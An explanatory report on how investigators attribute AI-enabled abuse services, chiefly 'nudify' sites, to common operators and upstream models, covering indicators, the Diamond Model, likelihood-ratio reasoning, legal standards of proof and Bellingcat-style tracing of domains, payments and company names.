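# Attributing AI-enabled abuse campaigns to common operators and upstream models

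## What is being attributed, and the terms investigators use

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for a hostile or criminal act. In computing, cyber threat intelligence analysts do most of this work. They collect the traces that attackers leave and compare them across incidents to try to work out which incidents involve the same people. The field developed around break-ins to computer networks, but investigators now also apply its methods to abuse that uses generative AI, including fraud, fake sexual images of real people and covert propaganda. In these cases, they want to know both who runs the operation and which AI model produced the output.

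An invented case shows how easily the two get mixed up. Three websites offer to "undress" anyone whose photograph a customer uploads. Their names differ, but all three sell credits called gems, play the same looping animation on the front page and misspell the same word at the checkout. A prosecutor with complaints from several victims asks who is behind this, which is really four questions:

- Do the three sites share an operator, meaning the person or group that runs them?
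- Who is that operator?
- Does anyone sponsor the operator, by paying for the work or directing it?
- Which upstream model makes the pictures, whatever name the sites give it?

Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. Even if the prosecutor proves that one man runs all three sites, he may be sending each site's photographs to a different model. Three strangers could also run sites that share one system. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) examined twenty undressing sites and found that several sold white-label access, which let a buyer open a site with its own branding and prices while the seller's system made the pictures. Three buyers who have never met could easily end up with the same gems and the same misspelling because they bought from the same seller. There may also be no model. 404 Media's *A Network of AI ‘Nudify’ Sites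 Are a Front* describes sites that promised to undress photographs but infected visitors with password-stealing malware. The researchers who analysed them believed that Fin7, a Russian cybercrime group, ran them.

### From the model to the victim

Each of the three sites is an abuse service, meaning a website, app, bot or interface that sells AI output or AI access for harmful use. Its supply chain begins with the developer that trained the model. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, counted 181 undressing sites in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) and reported that such tools typically build on open models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. Anyone can download these models and run them privately without the developer knowing. Other models stay on the servers of a company, called the model provider, and people use them through accounts.

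A hosting provider rents out the servers that run the website and, if the operator runs the model privately, the model too. A reseller may sell the operator access to a model provider's service through pooled, fraudulent or stolen accounts. The site is often a wrapper, a service that adds its own instructions and interface to someone else's model. The customer uploads a photograph and pays. The victim is the person in the photograph, who may have had no dealings with any of the other parties.

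| Layer | Traces it leaves | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of an open model | Patterns in the output | Anyone who has the output and a way to test it |
| Model provider | Account details, requests, payments, network addresses | The provider, and authorities that obtain its records |
| Hosting provider | Server addresses, rental and login records | Anyone for many of the addresses, the host alone for the records |
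| Reseller | Customer lists, access keys, forwarded requests | The reseller; the model provider sees the reseller's accounts |
| Wrapper | Domain names, page code, payment options | Anyone who visits |
| Customer | Uploads, sign-on details, payments | The operator, sign-on service and payment company, each in part |
| Victim | The picture and the accounts that spread it | The victim, the platform, the police |

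Some of the companies in this chain serve a large part of the trade. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an audit of 85 undressing sites by the publication Indicator. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and Google provided sign-on for 53. The presence of a Google button on two sites is not evidence that they share an operator, but Google's records might connect them through a developer account. Payment traces are more specific to an operator but harder to collect. ISD found explicit cryptocurrency wallet addresses on only 20 of its 181 sites, and several payment processors generate a new address for every transaction.

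The link between site and model is the least documented in the chain. Ding and colleagues write that undressing sites advertise generative AI without naming the model, and that they know of no study of how these sites relate to the underlying models. One model can also have many interfaces. ISD's remark about Stable Diffusion and Flux describes the trade as a whole, so it gives the prosecutor only a reasonable first guess about the three sites.

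### Indicators, clusters and names

An indicator is a concrete trace that analysts can match between cases. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) adopts an existing division of indicators into three kinds. Atomic indicators are single facts, such as a domain name, an email address or a network address. Computed indicators are the results of a calculation. The usual example is a hash, a short string that stays the same as long as the file does. Behavioural indicators are combinations of actions, such as a certain style of deceptive email to junior staff followed by remote logins to other machines. Behavioural indicators overlap with what analysts call TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures), the working habits by which they recognise an actor who has changed every domain and file.

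*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) sets out a scheme that many analysts use to organize this information. In each event, an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim, and these four elements form the corners of a diamond. Each corner has its own confidence value, since an analyst may be sure of the server but only guessing at the person. For the three sites, the adversary is the operator and the capability is the model with its wrapper. The infrastructure consists of domains, servers and payment accounts, and the victim is the woman in the photograph.

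These terms fit undressing sites a little awkwardly. Caltagirone and colleagues separate the adversary operator, who carries out the intrusion, from the adversary customer, who stands to benefit from it. Their "customer" is often closer to a sponsor, whereas an undressing site has customers in the ordinary sense, and they choose the victims.

Lines join the corners of the diamond, and analysts "pivot" along them from what they know to what they don't. For example, a domain leads to a server, and the server to the other domains on it. A shared server is weaker evidence of a common owner when many unrelated sites also use it. *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024), by the investigative outlet Bellingcat, examined the hosting history of a group of look-alike undressing sites. Some were on servers with thousands of unrelated websites. Others were on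 a dedicated server with a short list of domains, many of them related to deepfake pornography, and Bellingcat treated only this second finding as a clue to a common owner.

The five lines of the basic diamond connect every pair of points except adversary and victim. (An extended version joins these two through the adversary's motives.) So an investigator who starts from a victim has to reach the adversary through infrastructure or capability. The capability route can work well with custom malware, but with a rented model it leads only as far as the model provider, unless the provider searches its own records.

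Events that seem to belong together form a cluster, called an activity group in the Diamond Model. The analyst defines the question, lists the relevant features, gives each a weight above 0 and up to 1, and groups the events by how well they match. In one worked example, Caltagirone and colleagues take 17 items, some single events and some sequences of events, and look for a shared network address, a shared file hash and the same three-step procedure. This produces three groups and leaves three items ungrouped.

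Which features matter depends on the question being asked. Caltagirone and colleagues warn that features good enough to group events by adversary will not always reveal which malware had a common developer. Likewise, features that identify a common operator may not identify a common model. To learn whether the three sites share an operator, the prosecutor would give a high weight to a common wallet or administrator's email address and a low one to the page design. None of these would help to show whether the sites share a model, for which the evidence has to come from the pictures, the site's responses or somebody's records. A cluster built to answer one question is therefore the wrong one to cite in answer to the other. Errors also spread, because an analyst who puts one event in the wrong group will compare later events with that contaminated group.

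Security firms label each cluster and draw its edges by different methods, so one firm's campaign may be larger or smaller than another's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses labels such as GTG-20006, where the letters stand for "Generative Threat Group". Anthropic, which runs the Claude models, describes its attribution of that group as consistent with public reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard, a name for a Russian espionage actor. This connects two labels and gives some information about the sponsor, but it does not identify the individuals, although Anthropic did find one operator's online handle.

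Linking a label to a person takes other evidence. Rid and Buchanan describe how Nathaniel Hartley of the security firm CrowdStrike did this in 2014. Registration data connected an intruder's handle, "cpyy", to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo albums had a folder named "office" with pictures of military hats and buildings, which Hartley used to identify a location in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find the case convincing, though they note that other leading firms were more sceptical of research into online personas.

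### Three layers of certainty

Rid and Buchanan argue more broadly that attribution comes in degrees, and that investigators reduce uncertainty on three layers, which call for different skills. The technical layer concerns how the attack worked. The operational layer concerns what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker it needed, which analysts assess by comparing competing hypotheses. The strategic layer concerns who is responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical layer to the strategic, because a log file can show how an intruder got in but seldom what the intruder wanted. Better answers on the strategic layer usually need a wider "aperture", the intelligence community's word for the range of sources an investigation can draw on, such as intercepted calls or informants. This is one reason states with capable intelligence agencies do better at attribution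 than private firms.

Whether the three sites share an operator is a question for the scheme's lower two layers, while the operator's name and sponsor belong near the top. Motive may be easy to establish, since Rid and Buchanan concede that a criminal's wish for money is simpler to establish than a political aim.

The question about the model is often hard to answer, even though it looks technical and so should be among the easiest. Intruders commonly load their software onto the victim's network, as Rid and Buchanan observe, and investigators can take it apart there. A hosted AI model, however, stays on the provider's servers. The victim receives only a picture, a voice or a piece of text, and the investigator has to reason back from that to the model.

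### Marks that point to a model

Three kinds of mark can help with this reasoning. One is a model fingerprint, an unintended pattern in a model's outputs that arises from the model itself and may identify it. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) addresses the case of a wrapper, where the investigator can send questions to a service and read the answers but cannot look inside. The investigator compares the answers with those of known models and picks the closest match. However, the service's hidden instructions and settings also change the answers, so one model can look like two, and the true model may not be among the candidates.

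A watermark is a hidden signal that someone deliberately adds to a model's output so that its source can be recognised later. Li and colleagues note that watermarking a text model often means altering its weights, the numbers that training produces. A watermark can identify the source more clearly than a fingerprint can, but only if the developer added one, the operator did not remove it and the investigator can read it. The visible logos that undressing sites stamp on their pictures are also called watermarks, but they advertise a brand and are not evidence of which model made the picture. Gibson and colleagues found that some white-label buyers could replace the original platform's logo with their own.

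Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file that identifies the tool that made or edited it, sometimes with a cryptographic signature that makes later tampering detectable. The best-known format is C2PA, an industry standard. Unlike a fingerprint or a watermark, the record is stored alongside the content rather than in the pixels or words, so a screenshot does not preserve it. Investigators can therefore infer very little about a picture's origin from an empty metadata field.

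All three normally point to a model or a tool. If the prosecutor found the same fingerprint in pictures from all three sites, that would be evidence of a common upstream model, but the operators might still have no connection to each other.

### When everyone rents the same tool

Investigators met shared tools long before generative AI. Rid and Buchanan describe "digital quartermasters", suppliers that equip several hacking groups with the same software, and note that some code is now so common in intrusions that it hardly helps to identify anyone. They contrast this with Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and Duqu, a later piece of malware. The two shared key modules that were not widely available, and researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. Promotion can also be a shared service. *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's study for the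 research firm Graphika, describes a network of Facebook pages, linked by one phone number and a stock photo, that advertised four undressing services. Patane thinks the network may be for hire.

A rented AI model can be classed with shared code, though it supplies skill as well as software. Anthropic reports that a hacktivist with stolen access keys, several financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against many victims, work that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. The company concludes that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation.

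An attacker's methods may also be becoming less useful for attribution. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Of these accounts, 69% had used the model to develop capabilities, mostly malware, and 65% to disguise files or information. 80% had misused the same product, the coding agent Claude Code. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify, so the percentages may not hold for attackers in general. Within this group, though, writing malware with Claude Code is so common that it does little to distinguish one operator from another.

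A wallet, a login or a reused password can still point to a single operator, even when thousands of unrelated people rent the same model. Investigators also used to rely partly on style, skill and choice of tool, but a popular model makes those clues common to many operators.

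## How much a shared trait proves, and what standard of proof applies

A shared clue deserves more weight when unrelated campaigns rarely share it. Investigators can express this weight as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the clue if a hypothesis is true divided by the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. A clue with a ratio of 1 is useless because it is equally probable either way. A ratio of 100 strongly favours the hypothesis but does not by itself make it likely.

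To work out how likely it is, the investigator also needs a prior, meaning the probability before the clue turned up. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, give the rule that combines the two, known as Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% equals odds of 1 to 99. The posterior odds are the odds after the investigator takes the clue into account.

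### Do two services share an operator?

Suppose, for illustration, that two undressing sites picked at random have a 1% chance of sharing an operator. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 181 such sites, which make 16,290 possible pairs, so 1% would be about 163 pairs. A single operator with 18 sites would account for 153 of them, so the assumption is not far-fetched.

| What the two sites share | Probability if the operator is the same | Probability if the operators differ | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a common operator, starting from 1% |
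|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream model | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | About 3% |
| Private API key | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | About 83% |
| API key, where keys are widely resold | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | About 9% |

If the sites share a model, the odds of a common operator triple from a prior of 1:99 to 3:99. A common operator is still very improbable, at about 3%.

An API key is a secret string that a service sends with each request so that the model provider knows which account to charge. Unrelated operators rarely share a key, so a shared key is a much better clue. Of the 163 pairs with a common operator, about 81 would share a key. The rest would not, because their operators use a different key for each site. Of the 16,127 unrelated pairs, only about 16 would share a key. A pair with a shared key therefore has about an 83% chance of having a common operator.

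Now suppose that resellers sell the same keys to many customers, so that 5% of unrelated pairs share one. About 806 unrelated pairs would then share a key, roughly ten times the 81 genuine ones. Only the rate for unrelated pairs has changed, and it is usually harder to find out than the rate for pairs with a common operator. An investigator who finds a shared key should therefore check whether it also appears at sites that clearly have other owners.

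The prior can matter just as much. If a reliable informant had already raised the chance of a common operator to 20%, the shared model would raise it to 43% and the resold key to 71%. But an investigator should not count the same clue twice. Someone who compared two sites only because their front pages looked alike has already used the resemblance to choose the pair, and should not start from the 20% and then count it again.

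Differences between sites are also evidence about whether they share an operator. In the private key example, finding different keys on two sites has a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, which halves the odds of a common operator. A report that lists the matches but omits the mismatches will overstate the evidence for a common operator.

### Clues that come as a set

An investigator can multiply the ratios for several clues together only if the clues are independent. This means that finding one clue does not change the chance of finding another, whether the investigator assumes that the operator is the same or different.

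Two sites that use the same private key are drawing on one account with one provider, so they will probably use the same model whoever runs them. Once the investigator knows about the shared key, the shared model adds almost no evidence, and the probability of a common operator should stay close to 83%. Multiplying the two ratios as if the clues were independent gives 1,500 and raises the probability to about 94%, which is too high. The correct rule is to multiply the ratio for the first clue by the ratio for the second clue *given the first*.

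The prosecutor could make the same mistake with the three undressing sites that share gems, an animation and a misspelling. Suppose each trait has a ratio of 10. Treating them as independent gives a combined ratio of 1,000 and, from a prior of 1%, a 91% chance that any two of the sites have the same operator. But if one white-label seller supplied all three in a single template, they amount to one clue with a ratio of 10, and the chance is only 9%. Lund and Iyer note that some forensic scientists suggest Bayesian networks, diagrams of which facts influence which, for cases with several pieces of evidence. To draw one, the prosecutor would at least have to ask where the template came from.

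### Which model is behind a service?

The same arithmetic applies to a test for identifying the upstream model. Suppose that 5% of all services use a certain model, and that the test correctly flags 95% of those services (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of the others (its false-positive rate).

If 500 of 10,000 services use a particular model, a test that detects 95% of them and has a 2% false-positive rate will correctly flag 475 services and wrongly flag 190 of the other 9,500. About 71% of the 665 positive results are therefore right. Telling a jury that the test is 98% certain to have named the right model because its false-positive rate is 2% would be a serious error, known to lawyers as the prosecutor's fallacy.

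A positive result from the same test is much more likely to be right when the base rate, the share of services that use the model, is high. If half of all services used the model, about 98% of positive results would be right. If 1% did, only about 32% would be. A popular model is therefore easier to identify correctly, even though it is a poorer clue to the operator.

Repeating the test may not help much. Two positive results would raise 71% to over 99% if the errors were independent. But if a service's hidden instructions happened to make its answers resemble the target model's in one test, they would probably do so in the next.

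### The open-set problem

All of this assumes that the false-positive rate holds for the models investigators encounter. But a fingerprint test that returns the closest match from its library of known models will be wrong whenever the true source isn't in the library, which is known as the open-set problem.

Lund and Iyer's version of the likelihood ratio shows where the trouble comes from. When there are many possible sources, the bottom half of the ratio is a weighted average:

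likelihood ratio = Pr(evidence | suspected source) ÷ Σ wⱼ Pr(evidence | alternative source j)

Here Pr(evidence | source) is the probability of the evidence if that source produced it, and each weight wⱼ is the probability, before anyone examines the evidence, that alternative j is the true source if the suspected one is not. An alternative with a weight of zero has no effect on the result, however well it would explain the evidence. A test that always selects a model from its library gives a weight of zero to every model outside that library.

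Suppose the 2% false-positive rate comes from trials on library models only, but in the real market a fifth of the services that don't use the target model use an unlisted imitation of it, which the test mistakes for the target 80% of the time. Out of the same 10,000 services, the test still makes 475 correct identifications but now makes 1,672 false ones, so a positive result is right only about 22% of the time.

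A tester can reduce this risk by allowing the answer "none of these" and by checking the method on models deliberately left out of the library. Neither step removes the risk entirely, because a stricter threshold for declaring a match will miss more genuine matches, and the tester can't run this check on a model that nobody outside a criminal group has seen.

### Can an expert hand over a ratio?

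Statisticians disagree about whether a forensic expert should give a court a single likelihood ratio. Supporters, who are especially numerous in Europe, like that the expert supplies the ratio and the juror supplies the prior. Some of them also think a margin of error on the ratio makes no sense, because the ratio already reflects all of the expert's uncertainty.

Lund and Iyer, who work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reject this. In Bayesian theory the ratio belongs to the person who makes the decision, and a juror may find different alternatives plausible than the expert does, or weight them differently. They accept that a ratio can be a useful way to communicate, but want experts to show how much it changes under different reasonable assumptions. In the API key example, an honest report would give a range from 10 to 500 and explain that the ratio depends on how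 widely people resell keys.

Lund and Iyer also describe "black-box" studies, in which practitioners judge constructed cases whose answers the researchers know. These studies can measure an error rate, but Lund and Iyer warn that someone still has to choose which constructed cases resemble the real one.

### How analysts state their uncertainty

Most attribution reports use words such as "likely" instead of ratios. US intelligence agencies take these words from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which ties seven sets of terms to ranges of probability. The examples above fall into most of these ranges.

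| Terms | Probability | Example from above |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Common operator, given a shared model (3%) |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Common operator, given a resold key (9%) |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Model named correctly, with an unlisted imitation in use (22%) |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | – |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Model named correctly (71%) |
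| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Common operator, given a private key (83%) |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | – |

A confidence level (low, moderate or high) is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. The 83% in the table counts as "very likely", but an analyst who had guessed how often strangers share keys should have low confidence in it. ICD 203 does not allow analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

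ICD 203 does not define the three confidence levels. The National Intelligence University found that, as a result, analysts and agencies distinguished between them inconsistently. "High confidence" may therefore mean different things in reports from different organisations.

ICD 203 also requires analysts to identify and assess plausible alternative explanations, and to list developments that would change their minds. The directive doesn't cover purely law enforcement information, so the prosecutor doesn't have to follow it, but she would benefit from meeting these two requirements anyway.

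Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses the same vocabulary of likelihood in an attribution framework that it published in 2025. The framework has three levels:

- An activity cluster usually needs at least two related events and a written explanation of why the link is more than coincidence. Nobody has to know who is responsible.
- A temporary threat group needs enough evidence for analysts to be confident that a single actor is at work. They normally watch the activity for at least six months first, though an unusually rich set of data can shorten the wait.
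- A named threat actor needs high confidence, several reliable sources and multiple items of evidence for every corner of the Diamond Model.

An internal review board checks each promotion, and the process can take years. Unit 42 described the Bookworm malware in 2015. In 2023 it linked that activity to a group it calls Stately Taurus, but it completed the link between the group and the malware only in 2025.

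Analysts also grade every piece of evidence on the Admiralty System, using letters from A to F for the source's reliability and numbers from 1 to 6 for the information's credibility. The company's own monitoring data starts at A. A network address starts at 4, "doubtfully true", because it can host many unrelated services and be reassigned quickly. An analyst can raise the grade if, for example, the address is written into the code of malware that is actively communicating with it.

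These grades are sensible, but they combine how certain a fact is with how much it proves, which the likelihood ratio keeps separate. Analysts may be certain that two sites use the same server, but that may prove very little about whether they share an operator. Unit 42 does tell analysts to treat common tools and generic infrastructure as weak indicators, which is an informal use of the likelihood ratio. It gives no figure for how often its groupings turn out to be wrong.

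### What level of proof each action needs

A model provider can ban an account under its own terms of service without going to court, and no legal standard of proof fixes how sure it must be. Because it can restore an account after a mistake, a fairly modest probability may be enough. It needs evidence about the specific account but not the customer's name, so a 9% chance that a second account has the same owner justifies investigating that account but not closing it.

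Naming someone in public is harder to undo. Unit 42 reserves its named groups for high-confidence judgements, partly because a wrong name leads defenders to spend effort on the wrong threats and partly because an attacker may retaliate. A private person or company can also sue for defamation. Naming an individual probably requires at least a "very likely" judgement backed by good sources.

In the United States, the police generally need probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court described this as a "fair probability" that a search will find evidence of a crime. Courts have declined to turn the standard into a percentage, but it can be less than an even chance. It is important for attribution because a warrant can produce payment and login records that investigators could otherwise only infer from external clues.

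A civil court normally requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a claim is more likely true than not. This standard supports damages or a permanent order to shut down a service. A plaintiff that wants a temporary order before trial must show, among other things, that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Microsoft filed a civil suit against the Storm-2139 network, which sold illicit access to Microsoft's AI services.

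To convict a particular defendant, a prosecutor must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Evidence that three sites have one operator can help a great deal, but she also needs evidence connecting the defendant to the sites. A victim who wanted to sue the model provider would need to identify the model, but the prosecutor may never need to, since her case is about what the operator did.

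A high probability does not always meet these standards, because courts are wary of bare statistics. The 83% from the shared key might therefore fall short of a preponderance, even though it is well above 50%. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts driver blamed a bus company for forcing her off the road, mainly because it was the only company licensed to run buses on that street. The state's highest court held that mathematical chances somewhat in her favour were not enough. By the same reasoning, the fact that most undressing sites use a certain model would be weak proof that a particular site does.

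### Getting a classifier into court

A judge must admit a test result before a jury can weigh it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, describes the thresholds in US federal courts. A party offering expert evidence must show by a preponderance that its method is reliable, even in a criminal trial. The standard for authenticity is lower. The party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party claims it is. A printout can therefore be authentic even if the test that produced it doesn't work.

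Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires experts to base their testimony on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and to apply those methods reliably to the case. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges consider whether a method has been tested and peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely experts accept it. There is no maximum error rate, and an unknown rate does not automatically exclude the testimony.

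Rulings on older forensic methods give some idea of how model fingerprints might fare in court. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed evidence from STRmix, a program that analyses mixtures of DNA and had produced a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The court was satisfied with the program's testing, peer review and low error rate. Maryland's highest court was stricter in *Abruquah v. State* (2023), holding that the available studies didn't support an examiner's unqualified statement that bullets came from the defendant's gun. That year, a New Jersey appeals court held in *State v. Arteaga* that a defendant identified with the help of facial recognition was entitled to details of the software, including its error rates.

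A model fingerprint that has performed well in the laboratory but hasn't been tested on disguised services is probably closer to the Maryland case than to the DNA program. An expert might be able to testify that the output is consistent with a particular model, but not that the model definitely produced it.

The rules leave a gap when no expert testifies. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it. Judging by its title, Bellin's article proposes hearsay law as the solution. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

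The committee's own answer was to propose a new Rule 707, which would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to machine output that a party offers without an expert. The rule is not in force. The committee published a draft in August 2025, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to seek comment on the new version. The law firm Proskauer reports that the Standing Committee, the body above it, also took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. By the autumn, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

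The revised draft is still a useful guide to what a sceptical judge may ask. It would ordinarily require an expert, and its accompanying note asks:

- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case,
- whether its training data suit the case,
- whether others can reproduce or audit the output,
- whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to it.

If nobody can explain how the system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them, unless validation studies show a low error rate. A fingerprinting method that a provider refuses to disclose to the defence would do badly on most of these points.

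A defendant may also claim that the evidence itself is a deepfake. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who replied to a Federal Judicial Center survey had seen such a challenge to a photograph, video or recording. The committee has nevertheless drafted a Rule 901(c) to keep in reserve. Under that draft, a challenger would have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated the item. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic.

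Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules, has listed facts that could support such a challenge, including odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. An investigator who saved only screenshots from the three undressing sites would have trouble answering a challenge based on several of these.

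## Linking services from outside by their domains, payments and code

An investigator without a warrant or a contact at the model provider can still learn a good deal from what a service shows its customers. Every site needs an address, a server and a way to take money, and an operator with several sites will often reuse some of these. The most detailed public example is Bellingcat's investigation of Clothoff, one of the most popular undressing sites, and three similar services, Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes. Bellingcat concluded that all four belonged to one "loosely affiliated" network. They may or may not share an operator, because nearly every clue could also be explained by the sites having bought from the same supplier.

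### Domains and servers

Investigators can start with WHOIS, the public register of domain owners, but ISD found that privacy services hid the owner's details for 144 of its 181 undressing sites. For those sites, investigators can still compare the registrar (the company that sold the domain), the registration date and the server. Many sites buy from the same few companies, so a match is usually weak evidence that two sites share an operator. ISD's counts can be used to estimate how weak it is.

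Suppose an operator uses the same suppliers for all of its sites, and unrelated operators choose theirs independently. If a share *p* of all sites use a supplier, two sites with a common operator will both use it with probability *p*, and two unrelated sites with probability *p*², so the likelihood ratio is 1/*p*. Real operators are less consistent, which would lower the ratio.

| What both sites use | Sites out of 181 | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a common operator, starting from 1% |
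|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare (delivery and protection) | 104 | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| Google Tag Manager (visitor tracking) | 93 | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| Namecheap (registrar) | 65 | 2.8 | 2.7% |
| Vercel (hosting) | 28 | 6.5 | 6.1% |

The value of a shared network address as evidence of common ownership depends on whose address it is. ISD counts ten domains on a single Vercel address as one sign of common ownership. But Vercel has long told customers to point their domains at one standard address, so those ten sites may have nothing in common except their host. ISD also found nine domains that share both an address and a favicon, the small icon in a browser tab. That is better evidence, because unrelated sites on the same host would normally have different icons.

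Bellingcat found stronger evidence in a dedicated server that hosted 35 domains, with names that included "Clothoff", "Undress" and "deepnudify". Most of them began pointing to the server on the same two dates in 2023. This more or less rules out coincidence, but a white-label seller could also explain the pattern, since it would naturally host buyers' sites on its own server and might move them all on the same day.

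Redirects are similarly weak evidence of a common operator. Some Undress domains sent visitors on to Clothoff, which shows that whoever controlled those domains wanted Clothoff to have the traffic. That person could be Clothoff's operator or an affiliate, a marketer who earns commission on the customers they send. At least 12 of ISD's sites had pages for recruiting affiliates, and one programme offered them up to 40% of the revenue. A referral code in the redirect would favour the affiliate explanation.

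### Identifiers in the page

Analytics services give each customer an identifier, which appears in the code of every page that the customer tracks. Two sites with the same identifier send their visitor statistics to the same account. A match between two sites' Google Tag Manager identifiers could therefore be strong evidence that the sites are linked, although the mere presence of Tag Manager on both is almost no evidence.

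Indicator found Google's sign-on button on most of the sites in its audit. The link behind the button contains a client ID that belongs to one developer project. Outsiders can compare these IDs between sites, but only Google can see who registered the project.

These matches can also arise from a shared supplier, such as a white-label seller that handles logins and statistics for its buyers. Someone who clones a competitor's page may also copy its analytics code, which makes the clone appear to belong to the competitor. An investigator can test for copying by checking which site had the identifier first and whether the rest of the page is also a copy.

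ISD relied heavily on favicons. In a close study of 28 high-traffic sites, it identified at least 12 groups of domains by comparing hashes of their icons. It also found five groups with a shared network address, five matches between contact emails and three cases in which the terms of service confirmed a common entity. The email matches are probably worth more than the icons, because anyone can copy an icon but somebody has to read the mail. (A support contractor with several clients might read it for all of them.)

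ISD is very likely right that fewer operators run these sites than the number of domains suggests. The figure of 12 groups is less certain, because some of the groups may consist of one seller's customers.

### Payments

Unrelated services are more likely to share a server than an account that receives their money. When Bellingcat chose to pay by cryptocurrency on Clothoff and DrawNudes, both sites led to the same account at the exchange Coinbase, named "ClothOffAI". The two services also had the same account name and photo at Plisio, another payment company. This is the best evidence in the investigation that the two services were connected, because an independent DrawNudes would have been sending its revenue to a competitor's account.

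A white-label deal could still explain it, if Clothoff supplied the system behind DrawNudes and collected the money on its behalf. The two services would then have separate operators who did business with each other. The Coinbase account also covers only two of the four services.

The card payment pages link more of the network, but the evidence is weaker. Bellingcat found that the four services' payment pages used the same template, and that three of them named the same company, Golden Falcon FZCO, as the copyright holder. Golden Falcon is registered in a free zone in the United Arab Emirates, where Bellingcat could not look up its owner. A payment agent with several clients would produce the same pattern, and Indicator found that some undressing sites do take card payments through an intermediary, Luxury Fintech.

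Payment accounts may also belong to people who know little about the business. Clothoff used "dealers", salespeople who chatted with customers and gave them links to individual accounts. ISD describes a site that recruits dealers through a public Google form and advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month for passing on payments from their own Venmo or Cash App accounts. An investigator who traced one of those accounts might identify only a person who had answered the advertisement.

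Bellingcat followed one payment trail to a person. Clothoff's dealers told customers to buy video game keys from a certain seller on the marketplace G2A, and credited them with coins for making fake nudes. The seller's profile listed a Delaware company whose chief executive was an entrepreneur in Valencia. A second G2A account, which sold some of the same keys under identical titles, listed a New Zealand company in which the same man held 96 of the 100 shares. He was also on the board of a gaming site that had once listed the company named on DrawNudes.

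These links reinforce one another and connect his companies to Clothoff's finances, but they don't show that he ran the service. A businessman who processed payments for several clients would have much the same links. Bellingcat wrote only that he "may be" behind the network, and he did not reply to its questions.

### Company names

Offlimits (2025), a Dutch online-safety organisation, found that most undressing sites give no information about who provides them. When a site names a company, an outsider can look it up in a public register, but the operator supplies that name and it may be false.

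Bellingcat found a British company, Itai Tech, named on Undress and Nudify sites and in old copies of at least three Clothoff sites. Clothoff's main site named an Estonian company, BS Europe. A year after Bellingcat published its findings, the owner of BS Europe told it that the company's name had been used without authorisation and that the company had never owned the sites or taken money from their users. This may be true, because the people around these services invented other credentials. A gaming site connected to the network listed an affiliate of the accountants Ernst & Young, which denied any relationship. Clothoff also gave an interviewer a portrait of its chief executive that appears to be AI-generated.

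A stolen company name can help link sites to each other. If three sites use the name of the same obscure firm, they probably got it from one person or one template, although the firm has nothing to do with them. The name can therefore be fairly good evidence that the sites are connected but poor evidence of who owns them.

Genuine records can also be incomplete. ISD found that one of the busiest sites was registered in both England and Belize, had terms of service under Estonian law, and used one entity to collect the money and another to provide the service. A prosecutor who found only the English company might identify the wrong people, even if its records were genuine.

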